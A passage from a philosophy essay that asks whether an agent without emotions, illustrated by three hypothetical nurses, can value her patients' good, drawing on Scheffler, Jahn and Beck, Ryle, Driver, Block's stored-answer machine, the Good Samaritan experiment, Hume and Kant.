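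Blaiklock doubts that such creatures are even possible. He suggests that a creature truly without emotions would have no curiosity or interests and would probably be catatonic. He thinks that Data, the supposedly emotionless android in *Star Trek*, has emotions after all because he pursues interests and concerns. By the same reasoning, nurse B must have some feelings, or she would not act at all. This assumes that having an interest in something is always an affective state. Anyone who accepts that assumption will find nurse B impossible, but it needs its own argument, because her case raises the question of whether someone can be moved without affect.

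### Valuing without believing valuable

Kubala accepts most of Scheffler's account but rejects the first condition. His main example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is not valuable: athletes earn too much for the good they do, fans invent rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and spectators are wasting their time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. He starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and talks about football with his friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and disappointed when Germany loses, and he considers both reactions appropriate. But he has not judged that football is valuable. Kubala calls this case Ignorance, because Rafael hasn't noticed what has happened to him. Later someone points it out and asks whether following football is a worthy pursuit, and Rafael still says no. Kubala calls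 this Denial.

Perhaps Rafael values only the excitement of the tournament, which he could judge valuable because it brings people together. Kubala answers that this depends on what he does after the tournament. If he keeps watching football, and his spirits still rise and fall with the results, he values football. In a second example, a viewer watches a trashy television show every week and would be upset if the broadcaster cancelled it, but she cannot name anything good about it. She doesn't value it merely as a way to relax, because other shows would relax her more and she doesn't want to watch them.

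A defender of Scheffler can insist that Rafael and the viewer must implicitly believe that these things are good. Kubala replies that the only evidence for the belief would be their emotions and motivations, so those would come first in the explanation anyway. This is a good reply, but he is less convincing about the third condition. He needs the viewer to experience her sadness about a cancellation as appropriate without believing that the show was any good, and he suggests that the cancellation would seem to merit sadness if only because she is emotionally vulnerable to it. But a man with a phobia of moths is emotionally vulnerable to them and knows that his fear is unmerited. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, uses a more modest and familiar example against Lewis. Someone may be very concerned to have her surroundings clean and neat while doubting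 that this is of great value.

If Kubala is right, Scheffler's account keeps only the susceptibility to emotion, the sense that the emotions are appropriate, and the disposition to treat certain considerations as reasons. This makes matters worse for nurse B, who now meets one condition out of three instead of two out of four, because her belief no longer counts. But Kubala's examples do not bear on the conditions she fails. Rafael has the emotions without the belief, so his case can show that the belief is unnecessary, but it leaves open whether the emotions, which nurse B lacks, are necessary.

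Kubala identifies the things we value only as means as those we would abandon "without a sense of loss" if we could get the same benefits elsewhere. This test needs a small change to apply to nurse B, because she would feel no loss whatever she abandoned. The test should instead be whether she would abandon the thing at all. Nurse A would leave her patients for an easier job with the same bonus, while nurse B would stay for as long as they needed her.

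### Barak's depression

Scheffler says that valuing "involves" the four elements on his list, but Jahn and Beck point out that this word is ambiguous. The emotions could be part of valuing, or they could be typical effects of it. Kubala reads them as necessary conditions for valuing. If they are only effects, nurse B may value her patients' good.

Jahn and Beck build their paper on the difference between two accounts of valuing. On the surface account, to value something is to have the dispositions characteristic of valuing it to a sufficient degree. On the layer account, it is to have a particular mental state that represents the thing as valuable. That state normally causes the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing but not part of it.

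They illustrate the difference with Barak, who at first is a devoted partner to Abby. He works through tensions with her, shares her ups and downs and takes her needs seriously in his decisions. Then he has trouble at work, loses touch with close friends and falls ill. He begins to forget what Abby needs and to respond less to her good and bad news. They talk, and he tells her he still values their partnership. Eventually he becomes severely depressed and loses almost all of the dispositions, but if asked, he would sincerely say that he still values the partnership.

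In the early years both accounts imply that Barak values the partnership. At the time of the conversation he still has some of the dispositions, so a surface theorist may be unsure, while a layer theorist will probably say he values the partnership. During the depression the two accounts disagree. The surface account implies that he no longer values the partnership, because the dispositions have gone. A layer theorist can take his sincere avowal as enough evidence that the inner state has survived, much as some philosophers take a sincere "I believe it" as enough evidence of belief. That seems generous to Barak, since he could be sincere but mistaken, and may be remembering what he used to value.

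One could also say that Barak's depression only masks his dispositions, as packing masks the fragility of a glass, since a drug that cured him might bring them all back. Jahn and Beck reply that the disposition to give weight to Abby's needs is different from the disposition to do so when not depressed. Barak has lost the first, which they take to be the one that matters for valuing.

Nurse B is nearly the reverse of Barak, who has an avowal but almost no dispositions to support it. She would make the same avowal about her patients, and she has all the behavioural and deliberative dispositions that go with it, but not the emotional ones. A layer theorist who is willing to believe Barak therefore has far more reason to believe Nurse B. The inner state has its usual effects on what she does, what she notices and how she decides. The reason it doesn't affect her emotions may be that she has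 none.

Whether nurse A values her patients' good depends on what kind of state valuing requires. Jahn and Beck allow it to be belief-like, as in Smith's theory, or desire-like, as in Lewis's. If a belief is enough, nurse A values her patients' good, and the layer account has the same problem as Smith's. The account does better if it requires a desire-like state. She then doesn't value their good, since the bonus is the only thing she wants for itself or for what it buys. Svavarsdóttir treats valuing as a desire-like attitude toward the thing itself, which grounds stable motivational, emotional and deliberative dispositions, along with a disposition to pay attention to the thing. A layer theorist still has to explain why nurse B's state is the same as that of a nurse who feels pity, and not a different state with many of the same effects. Nobody can inspect the state directly, and a theorist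 who identifies it by its effects must decide whether the emotional ones are optional.

The difficulty on the surface account is the phrase "to a sufficient degree". Jahn and Beck allow the conclusion that an agent with none of the emotional dispositions does not value the thing, but they do not argue for it, and their definition does not imply it. People who value their partnerships often lack a few of the dispositions, so someone who wants to exclude nurse B must explain why lacking one whole class is worse than lacking the same number spread across all three. Nurse A is easier to exclude, since her good conduct toward patients depends on the bonus and she gives their needs no weight of their own. Nurse C has only one of the three classes of disposition, which seems too few on any reasonable threshold.

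Jahn and Beck also mention a stricter view that valuing requires both the inner state and the dispositions. They see no advantage in it. On this view, Barak would not count as valuing his partnership while depressed, and the view would lack the practical benefits of the surface account. It would probably exclude nurse B too.

### Partial matches

All of these theories seem to imply that an agent either values something or doesn't, though cases near the border are hard to judge. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher of mind, thinks that many attitudes don't allow a yes-or-no answer. He first developed this view for belief. He says that to believe something is to match the "dispositional stereotype" for believing it, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. The stereotype includes how a believer behaves and thinks, and what she experiences. He has since extended the view to attitudes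 in general, including valuing.

Jahn and Beck describe the kind of case that motivates Schwitzgebel. A teacher readily says that boys and girls can be equally good at mathematics, but she consistently overestimates her male pupils, underestimates the girls, and has to force herself to show appreciation for the girls' skills. In Schwitzgebel's view, she partly believes what she says and partly doesn't, and once we have described her dispositions, there is no further fact to discover about whether she believes it. The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who think that beliefs are stored representations, reply that she has two beliefs, one that guides what she says when she reflects and another that guides how she treats her pupils.

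Nurse B also matches a stereotype only in part. She behaves and deliberates like someone who values her patients' good, but has none of the associated experiences. Schwitzgebel's view implies that she values it in some respects and not in others. It is tempting to credit the teacher with two beliefs because her dispositions conflict, whereas none of nurse B's dispositions work against her patients, so there is no second attitude to attribute to her. She is like someone who speaks Spanish fluently but cannot read it. One could say that this person knows Spanish, doesn't know it, or knows it up to a point, but it is more useful to say that she can speak it and not read it.

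The daughter's complaint is right if she means that nurse B is not moved by her mother's happiness or distress, but wrong if she means that her mother's needs do not count with nurse B. Rephrasing either claim as one about what nurse B "really" values does not make it any truer.

### Choosing between the theories

The table gives each theory's answer to the question whether the nurse values her patients' good for its own sake.

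| Theory of valuing | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing it valuable | Yes | Yes | Only if she has beliefs |
| Desiring to desire it | Only if she wishes she cared | Only if she wants to have the desire | No |
| Desiring it, with a policy of treating the desire as justifying | No | Yes, if desire need not be felt | No |
| Scheffler's four conditions, or the last three | No | No | No |
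| Having a sentiment toward it | No | No, unless a sentiment can be unfelt | No |
| Surface account | No | Depends on the threshold | No |
| Layer account, with a desire-like state | No | Probably | No |
| Matching a stereotype | Poor match | Partial match | Poor match |

The theories seriously disagree only about Nurse B. Jahn and Beck argue that the choice between the surface and layer accounts depends largely on what we want the concept of valuing to do, as they think it does in the debate about belief. A layer account may offer deeper explanations of behaviour. Using a surface account lets us predict how people will act when it matters, and encourages them to examine how they live before they claim to value anything. Jahn and Beck add that someone who adopts the surface account because she values self-examination may then examine herself and discover that she has never had the dispositions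 for valuing it. They endorse neither account and leave room for pluralism, on which each is right in its own contexts.

These purposes favour different verdicts about the nurses, and a person can reach either one without being confused about what valuing is. A hospital manager who wants to know which nurse will still tell patients the truth when the bonus scheme ends needs to know about the nurses' reasons and policies, and nurse B's lack of feeling is irrelevant to him. A patient may hope that someone will be glad when she recovers, in which case a concept of valuing without emotions is no use to her.

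But purposes do not settle everything, because the examples that make emotion seem essential to valuing involve people who have emotions. Suppose a man visits his mother every Sunday and plans his week around her needs, but is not pleased when she recovers from an illness or sorry when she dies. Most people would doubt that he values her, and a theory of valuing should account for that doubt. If he also weeps at films and shouts at referees, his calm about his mother shows that she matters less to him than films and sport do. Nurse B is equally calm about everything, so her calm about her patients does not show that they matter less to her than other things do. The son's case therefore supports treating missing emotion as strong evidence against valuing in someone who can feel. Extending that conclusion to someone who cannot feel would require showing that emotion contributes something to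 valuing that the person's reasons and conduct do not already supply.

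## Whether reliable good conduct is enough

If emotion adds nothing to valuing that a person's reasons and conduct don't already supply, perhaps the reasons aren't needed either, and someone who reliably acts well has good values whatever goes on inside her. Few philosophers would put it so bluntly, but Gilbert Ryle's treatment of motives and Julia Driver's account of virtue both give this position serious support.

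### Motives without inner events

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argued that thinking of a motive, such as nurse B's, as something inside a person that her conduct only reveals rests on a "category-mistake". A foreigner watching his first game of cricket sees who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. But team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, not a further job. On Ryle's view, a visitor who has watched nurse B check the drip and report her own mistake, and then asks to see her concern for the patients, makes the same error.

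Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, explains how Ryle applied the idea to motives. On Ryle's account, when we say that a man boasted from vanity, we mean that the boast fits a general truth about him: whenever he sees a chance to win other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. We do not mean that a pang of vanity caused the boast. Ryle supports this by describing how we settle doubts about motives. Suppose a man leaves a well-paid post for a humble government job, and we wonder whether he acted from patriotism or to escape military service. Asking him may not help, because he may not be frank even with himself. So we look at what he says and does on other occasions to see whether he is timid and hates regimentation, or whether he cares little for money and would sacrifice anything to win the war.

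This is a fair account of how we find out about motives, but it doesn't follow that a motive is just the pattern we observe. Doctors diagnose infections from patterns of symptoms, even though an infection is distinct from its symptoms.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected that a man can boast from vanity just once without being a vain man. Alvarez agrees, and adds that Ryle has the order of explanation backwards. The trait depends on the motive, because nobody is generous unless generosity has moved him often enough. People also act out of character. She concludes that a motive is a familiar pattern linking a single action to the agent's aim and his belief that the action will serve it. In one of her examples, someone gives a patient a lethal overdose because the patient has a painful chronic condition. The motive is compassion if the aim is to end the suffering, but greed if the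 aim is to stop the cost of care from using up an inheritance.

A defender of reliable conduct can accept most of this. He is asking about nurse B over many years, not one night, and Alvarez accepts Ryle's point that a man can act from vanity without any feeling or impulse of vanity. His difficulty is that a motive requires an aim on Alvarez's account, so nurse C, who has no aim, has no motive, however regular her conduct is.

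Ryle may not have agreed that reliable good conduct is enough anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that people usually take him to have argued for behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. Owens (2014) argues that he was no behaviourist, and develops from Ryle's work a theory on which having a mind is a matter of dispositions to act, think *and feel*. Ryle wrote, in a remark that Alvarez quotes, that someone with a certain motive as a trait of character is inclined to make certain plans and indulge in certain daydreams. This supports Owens, because an inspector on the ward could not observe a daydream. Ryle gives us good reason to stop looking for an inner event behind each of nurse B's good deeds, but he does not show that only the deeds count.

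### Traits that do good

Driver offers more direct support in *Uneasy Virtue*, where she argues that a virtue is simply a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. Part of her case is that most people consider modesty a virtue, even though a modest person may underestimate his achievements. If she is right, some virtues involve a mistake, and Aristotle was wrong to think that every moral virtue requires practical wisdom. Because she judges a trait by its systematic effects, kindness remains a virtue when a kind act goes wrong, and spite does not become one when a spiteful act happens to do good. Driver allows that a particular virtue, such as generosity, may involve a particular state of mind, but denies that virtue in general requires one.

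The view that reliable good conduct is enough has an obvious appeal for patients. Helpfulness seems to be a good trait because it relieves distress, and nurse B relieves as much distress as a nurse who weeps for her patients.

Nurse A is a harder case for Driver. She tells the truth when it pays, a trait that does a lot of good on a ward with a bonus scheme. Most places have no such scheme, so the trait may well do more harm than good over her whole life, and Driver could then deny that it is a virtue. But if every hospital, shop and family paid people to be honest, the trait would do good everywhere and would be a virtue by Driver's standard. *Aesop's Fox*, a paper on Driver's theory, reports the more general objection that if the world were drastically different, traits that people have always considered pernicious would be virtues. Driver can accept this, because she judges a trait only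 by its consequences in the world where people have it. If callousness reliably did good, people would have reason to encourage it, but that would not obviously give them reason to think well of a callous person.

Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, also judged actions by their consequences, but he held that a person's motive does not change whether her action is right, although it matters a great deal to "the worth of the agent". A man who saves someone from drowning does what is right, even if he only hopes to be paid. By the same reasoning, nurse A does what is right each time she tells a patient the truth.

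A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected with the example of a tyrant who rescues his drowning enemy in order to torture him. Surely the tyrant does not act rightly. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. An intention is what the agent wills to do, and the tyrant wills something far worse than leaving the man to drown, with the rescue as its first step. A motive is "the feeling which makes him will so to do", and when it makes no difference to the act, it makes none to the act's morality. Nurse A does not plan to harm anyone after she has told the truth, so she differs from nurse B in motive alone. (Mill takes it for granted that a motive is a feeling, which anyone who credits nurse B with a motive has to deny.)

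Mill says the motive affects the worth of the agent, especially when it indicates "a good or a bad habitual disposition", from which useful or harmful actions are likely to come. This is close to Driver's view, because it treats the motive as a sign of future conduct. If this were the only reason the motive mattered, it would not matter in two nurses whose future conduct was certain to be equally good. The word "especially" suggests that Mill saw other reasons, but he gives none in his footnote.

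### A stored answer for everything

The philosopher Ned Block devised an example of two agents whose conduct is equally good in every situation, although only one of them deserves credit for it. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is about intelligence, which he defines as the possession of thought or reason. It argues against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it.

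Block imagines that a large and clever team lists every typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party makes sense throughout. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the team might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for an hour. Its replies would always be sensible, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it printed a clever pun, one of the programmers would have thought of it.

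Suppose that a committee of kind and experienced nurses has listed every situation that could arise on a ward, with the best response to each, and that nurse C always gives the response on the list. Her conduct matches nurse B's, and so does everything she *would* do, because the list includes situations that never come up. The kindness she shows would then belong to the committee. Block argues that his example extends to a robot with senses and limbs, provided that its senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time.

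One might object that by this reasoning any well-trained nurse's kindness belongs to her teachers. Block answers a similar objection about intelligence by saying that our intelligence is our own, even if our parents worked hard to produce it. Good teachers may give a nurse a concern for patients and some general knowledge of how to help them, but she works out for herself what a particular patient needs. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking black in one game and white in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his play is theirs.

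It is less clear that the argument works for values. Intelligence is an ability to work things out, so copying is no evidence of it, whereas a patient who needs water doesn't mind who first thought of bringing it. Still, the example seems to apply to values too. If a letter of condolence moves us, we think well of the writer, not the postman who delivered it.

Such a stored list would be impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings of these sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he needs only the logical possibility of such a machine, because his opponents are making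 a claim about what intelligence *is*. The same reply counts against the claim that good values simply are reliable good conduct, but not against the more modest claim that, in practice, reliable good conduct across a wide range of situations shows good values. No real nurse could store such a list, so a nurse who keeps responding well to problems that nobody foresaw must be doing more than looking up answers.

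Block also accepts that intelligent behaviour can come from many kinds of inner process, though not from a stored list of answers. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose brains process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So we can exclude nurse C without excluding nurse B. Nurse B's good conduct doesn't come from pity, as a colleague's might, but it may have a different source that is just as much her own. Anyone who wants to exclude her too must explain why acting on a reason without pity is more like looking up an answer than like thinking as a Martian does.

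### Feeling without behaviour

Other imaginary agents have the inner states without the usual behaviour. The best known are the super-Spartans of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who attacks behaviourism in *Brains and Behavior*. According to the teaching page *The Failure of Logical Behaviorism (Putnam)*, super-Spartans feel pain as much as anyone does but can suppress every involuntary sign of it, such as hopping about after stubbing a toe or jerking a hand back from a hot stove. Block mentions Putnam's super-super-Spartans, who lack even the *disposition* to show pain. He adds that we can equally imagine perfect pretenders, who have the disposition but no pain. If either case is possible, pain is not a disposition to behave in a certain way.

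A super-Spartan nurse might feel intense pity for her patients and look as calm as nurse B. If pity is part of having good values, nobody could tell from her conduct that she had them. But someone who thinks good conduct is enough can accept everything Putnam says about pain. Pain is bad for the person who feels it whether or not it shows, whereas we care about people's values largely because of what they lead people to do. A man who says he wishes everyone well, but would not cross a room to help anyone even if he had nothing to lose, is not very kind, rather than kind in a way that never shows.

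The philosopher Galen Strawson took the separation further in *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagined weather watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who hope for sun and dread storms but cannot behave in any way and have no dispositions to behave. If such creatures are possible, a desire is not a disposition to act. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, criticizes the reply that a weather watcher would bring out the sun if he could. If the triggering conditions of a disposition can be that broad, we can always attribute a disposition to anyone who has a desire, because other things being equal she would bring about what she desires if she could. No example could then count against the claim that every desire involves a disposition to act.

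A weather watcher who hopes that the storm will spare his neighbour seems to wish him well, so perhaps an agent can have good values without any good conduct. Super-Spartans and weather watchers are evidence that good conduct is not necessary for good values, but they do not show that an agent can have reliable good conduct without good values. The only evidence for that comes from nurse C's list and the perfect pretenders.

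### Counting what the nurse would do

A behaviourist can answer most objections that appeal to pretenders. Block notes that pain behaviour can come from an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain, and flawless nursing might similarly come from an overwhelming desire to appear kind. But a nurse with that desire would act differently from nurse B if nobody could ever find out what she did, or if she could look kind by doing something that harmed the patient. When two people have different final aims, we can usually describe a situation that serves one aim and not the other, and they would choose differently in it. The behaviourist can therefore distinguish nurse A from nurse B by behaviour alone, as long as that includes what they would do in situations that have never arisen.

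It is hard to find out what these agents would do. Two calculations, using invented figures, illustrate how much the answer depends on the conditions of the test.

Suppose a nurse has worked 1,000 shifts without a fault. If she had the same independent chance *p* of failure on every shift, the probability of this record would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So we can be 95% confident, in the statistician's sense, that her failure rate is below about 0.3%. That is a low rate, but it could still mean about 24 failures in a career of 8,000 shifts, and the estimate applies only to shifts like those she has worked. If the bonus scheme was running during all 1,000, the calculation puts no limit on her chance of failure on the first shift without it.

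Suppose we know that a nurse is either A or B, and think each equally likely. Another faultless shift with the bonus wouldn't help us tell which she is, because both nurses would almost certainly be faultless. Instead, the hospital suspends the bonus for one night, when a lie would save her an hour's paperwork. Say that nurse B would tell the truth with probability 0.95 and nurse A with probability 0.2. If the nurse tells the truth, the probability that she is B rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2), or about 83%. If she lies, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8), or about 6%. We learn more from this one night than from a thousand shifts with the bonus, provided that the nurse doesn't know it is a test, because nurse A would behave well if she suspected that her bonus depended on it.

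The same test can't distinguish nurse B from another nurse, C, whose list covers nights without a bonus. If C would also tell the truth with probability 0.95, the result doesn't change the odds that the nurse is B rather than C.

Even a complete record of what each nurse would do would have to mention her mental states. Nurse B, for example, would bring water to a thirsty patient only if she believed that he was thirsty and did not believe that he had to fast before an operation. Block credits Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach with the objection to behaviourism that a desire leads to particular behaviour only in combination with the person's other mental states. The surface account of valuing avoids this objection because its dispositions include ways of deliberating and feeling as well as acting.

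Suppose two nurses would act alike in every possible condition. They are unlikely to have different aims, since a difference would normally show in some condition. But one may have no aims, or only one may have feelings. The hospital manager can ignore both possibilities. Whether a nurse has any aims does seem to matter for judging her values, though, because a nurse who only produces responses from a list has no regard for her patients, good or bad. This defeats the claim that good conduct by itself amounts to good values, but leaves open whether a lack of feeling matters too.

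Some cases lie between nurses B and C. Block describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and uses the results to make a robot behave exactly as the philosopher would. He thinks the computer is only working out the movements of particles, not doing philosophy, though he admits that this needs some discussion. A similar simulation of nurse B would bring the patient water. It is much harder to dismiss than a list, because the calculation has to reproduce everything in nurse B that leads from noticing his thirst to fetching the jug, including whatever her regard for him consists in. One could still say that the simulation brings the water because the equations have a certain solution, and not because the patient is thirsty.

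### Seminarians in a hurry

The discussion so far has assumed that some people reliably act well. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments in social psychology to question this. One of their main examples was *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973), a study based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road and a Samaritan stops to help him.

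Darley and Batson gave questionnaires to 67 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to find out whether they valued religion as a means to other things, as an end in itself, or as a search for meaning. Later, 47 of them came one at a time to prepare a short talk, and the researchers used the results of 40. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, and others about the jobs that suit seminary students. An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk, telling some that they were late, others that the staff there were ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working for the experimenters and did not know which instructions the student had received.

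Sixteen of the 40 students offered some help, if only by telling someone else about the man. Five of the eight students with time to spare helped (63%), as did ten of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and one of the ten in a hurry (10%). Of the students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. Several times, a student on his way to give a talk about the parable stepped over the man. None of the measures of religiosity predicted who would help.

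Harman concluded from studies like this that there may be no such thing as character traits, at least as people ordinarily think of them. Doris took a more moderate view in *Lack of Character* (2002). He allowed that people have narrow traits, such as being honest in one particular kind of situation, but doubted that many have broad ones, such as being honest or compassionate across situations.

The experiment by itself is weak evidence for either conclusion. Each student met the man in the doorway only once, so nobody can tell from the results whether the same student would have helped on other occasions. The groups were small, and one more helper among the hurried students would have doubled their rate. The correlation between hurry and helping was 0.37 in size, so hurry accounted for about 14% of the variation in who helped. Character could explain much of the rest, since the questionnaires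 measured kinds of religious commitment and not compassion. Darley and Batson also found that among the sixteen who helped, religious outlook was related to how they helped. Some insisted on taking the man for coffee or telling him about Christ, whatever he said he needed, while those who scored high on religion as a search for meaning were more likely to listen to him. This finding needs as much caution as the others, because it is based on only sixteen people.

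Studies that follow the same people through several situations would give Doris better evidence. Darley and Batson cite an early one from 1928, in which Hartshorne and May found that a person who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in the next. But Darley and Batson also cite a later reconsideration of the question.

Defenders of virtue reply that Aristotle never expected most people to be virtuous, so a low rate of helping is not evidence against his view. This is fair, but it makes virtue too rare to explain much of what ordinary people do. Another reply is that the students who walked past may have cared about the man. Some of them seemed anxious afterwards, and they were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them. "Conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop," Darley and Batson write. Others said they had not realized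 the man might need help until they thought about it later.

Only someone who thinks a person's values include more than her reliable conduct can give this second reply. If conduct is all that counts, a student who cared about the man but hurried past him gets no credit for caring. Driver's account is also vulnerable, since a virtue in her sense must be a trait people can actually have. She could adopt Doris's narrow traits and say that helping strangers when one has time is a small virtue, because it does some good. A nurse with a thousand faultless shifts on a well-staffed ward might have a similarly small virtue, and the 0.3% bound would not apply on a night when half the staff were ill.

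## Whether a good motive can exist without feeling

If some of the students who hurried past the man in the doorway did care about him, most of us think better of them than of a student who never gave him a thought, because we are judging their motives. Judging motives explains why nurse C seems to lack good values however well she behaves, but it doesn't settle nurse B's case, because a motive may not have to be felt. David Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed about most of ethics, but both held that an action gets its moral worth from its motive, and both described good motives that come with little of the warmth people expect.

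### Hume on actions as signs

In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that when we praise an action, we regard only the motive behind it. He writes that "the external performance has no merit." We attend to what people do because we cannot observe their motives directly. As evidence, he points out that we withdraw blame when we discover that someone had a strong virtuous motive but circumstances unknown to us held it back. We then esteem him as much as if he had acted. An anxious seminarian would earn that esteem, provided that he had a strong concern and his hurry held it back.

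Hume concludes that the motive that first makes an action virtuous cannot be a regard for its virtue. Suppose that bringing a patient water is virtuous only because it comes from a virtuous motive. A nurse can then bring it because it is virtuous only if some other motive, such as humanity, has already made it so. Hume says we blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows that he lacks natural affection. The argument does not count against Nurse B, since she is thinking about the patient's thirst and not about the merit of relieving it.

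But Hume also describes someone whom nurse B's critics may think she resembles. A man who feels no gratitude may hate himself for it and return favours from a sense of duty, hoping to acquire the feeling by practice, or at least to hide from himself that he lacks it. Hume admits that people do this, but he thinks such actions have merit only because human nature contains a real motive, gratitude, that usually produces them. Nurse B is only partly like this man, because he is thinking about his duty, and perhaps about himself, while she is thinking about the patient.

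Hume's circularity argument depends on its first premise, that actions derive all their merit from motives. If the patient's thirst is by itself a reason to bring him water, a nurse can see that she ought to bring it before she considers anyone's motive, and can then bring it because she ought to. Hume's own discussion of honesty shows the difficulty this premise creates for him. He asks what natural motive a man has to repay a loan. He rules out self-interest because, unrestrained, it is the source of all injustice. The public interest is too remote to move most people, and a loan that must stay secret doesn't affect the public. Kindness to the lender provides no motive if the lender is an enemy, or a miser who will never use the money. Hume concludes that the motive to justice comes from education and human conventions. Nurse B, who tells a patient about a wrong dose because he is entitled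 to know, acts on a motive of this artificial kind. So does any honest person who has grown up among rules about what people owe each other.

### Whether a calm passion can be unfelt

Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Reason can tell us that one thing causes another, but if we are indifferent to both, knowing this does not move us to act. Every motive must therefore include a passion. If so, it seems that nurse B could know that water relieves thirst and still have no motive to fetch any.

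However, Hume thinks some passions are calm. They include benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. They cause little emotion and are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". Reasoning also causes little emotion, so people easily mistake a calm passion for a conclusion of reason. If Hume is right, someone who says that nurse B acts on reason alone may have overlooked a passion in her.

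A calm passion can still be strong. Hume says that when a passion has become a settled principle of action, it usually stops producing any "sensible agitation", because everything else in the person already yields to it. On his account, strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones. A nurse with twenty years' experience may feel little when a patient rings the bell, yet be harder to keep from the bedside than a tearful novice. Hume also claims that we disapprove of people whose passions are much stronger or weaker than is common. If he means strength rather than agitation, an unusually calm nurse may still be as benevolent as he would require.

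Hume says that calm passions involve little emotion, and earlier that passions may soften until they are "in a manner, imperceptible", but neither remark says that a passion can be wholly unfelt. He also holds that passions are impressions and that we cannot be mistaken about our own impressions, so it is puzzling that anyone should confuse a calm passion with reason. *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* argues that we feel calm passions but confuse them with reason because, unlike violent passions, they do not disrupt our natural or customary ways of thinking. This is probably the right reading, because Hume takes a passion to be something present to the mind, and it is hard to say what an unperceived one would be.

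So Hume would not have accepted nurse B as we have described her, but it is less clear whether his *explanation* of conduct needs feeling. Calm benevolence explains what the experienced nurse does because it steers her toward patients who need her, and it could continue to do so even if the last trace of sensation disappeared. But Hume would then lose his way of telling passions from beliefs. He says that a belief represents something, while a passion such as anger simply exists in us and, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, refers to nothing else. Anyone who thinks passions can be unfelt has to find another way to distinguish them from beliefs.

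### Kant's cold philanthropist

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a merchant who charges every customer, even a child, the same price because it is good for trade. The merchant acts in conformity with duty but not *from* duty. The same is true of nurse A when she tells the truth for her bonus.

Kant then considers people so sympathetic that they delight in spreading joy, with no thought of vanity or gain. He claims that their helpful actions have no true moral worth. The actions deserve "praise and encouragement, but not esteem", because they come from an inclination that happens to agree with duty. Next he supposes that one of these people is so overcome by grief that the distress of others no longer moves him. He helps them anyway, from duty alone, and in Kant's view his action now has moral worth for the first time. Finally, Kant imagines an honest man who is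 cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's sufferings. If he too helps from duty, Kant thinks he shows a worth of character higher than any a good-natured temperament could give him.

Just before describing the cold man, Kant remarks that it is hard to tell whether someone acts from duty when he also wants to do the thing. Taking away the man's sympathy makes the motive of duty visible. Kant does not say that the man is better for being cold, though readers often take him to be recommending coldness. Whether sympathy lowers the worth of an act that duty would have produced anyway is a matter of interpretation. According to Borges's *Emotion, Reason, and Action in Kant* (2019), most commentators think it doesn't, as long as respect for the moral law was a sufficient incentive.

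Both of Kant's unsympathetic men have feelings. One is full of grief, and the other endures his own sufferings with unusual patience and strength, so he must have some. They lack feeling *for other people*. The example therefore supports the claim that someone can have a good motive without sympathy, but extending this to an agent with no affect at all would take a further argument. Borges reports that Kant also praised the phlegmatic temperament as the one best suited to morality. That praise has the same limit, because a phlegmatic man can become angry, although he first considers whether he should.

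Nurse B helps because the patient needs help, and Kant might not count this motive as an inclination. He defines inclination as the dependence of desire on sensations, and her desire to help does not depend on any sensation. If anything moves her, it looks more like a principle. To act from duty, she would have to help on a maxim (a rule she has adopted for herself) that she could will everyone to follow, and hold the maxim for that reason. Kant thinks ordinary people use this test without being able to state it. Suppose nurse B would not take one patient's water for another without asking the first, however thirsty the second was. Then her concern for the second patient operates within limits that she would apply to anyone, and she is at least close to meeting Kant's requirement.

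The test also gives Kant a reply to Hume's circle. Someone in difficulty who is considering a false promise can ask whether he could will that everyone in difficulty make one. The answer does not depend on the motive he would have for keeping his word, so he can first discover that the false promise is wrong and then refrain for that reason.

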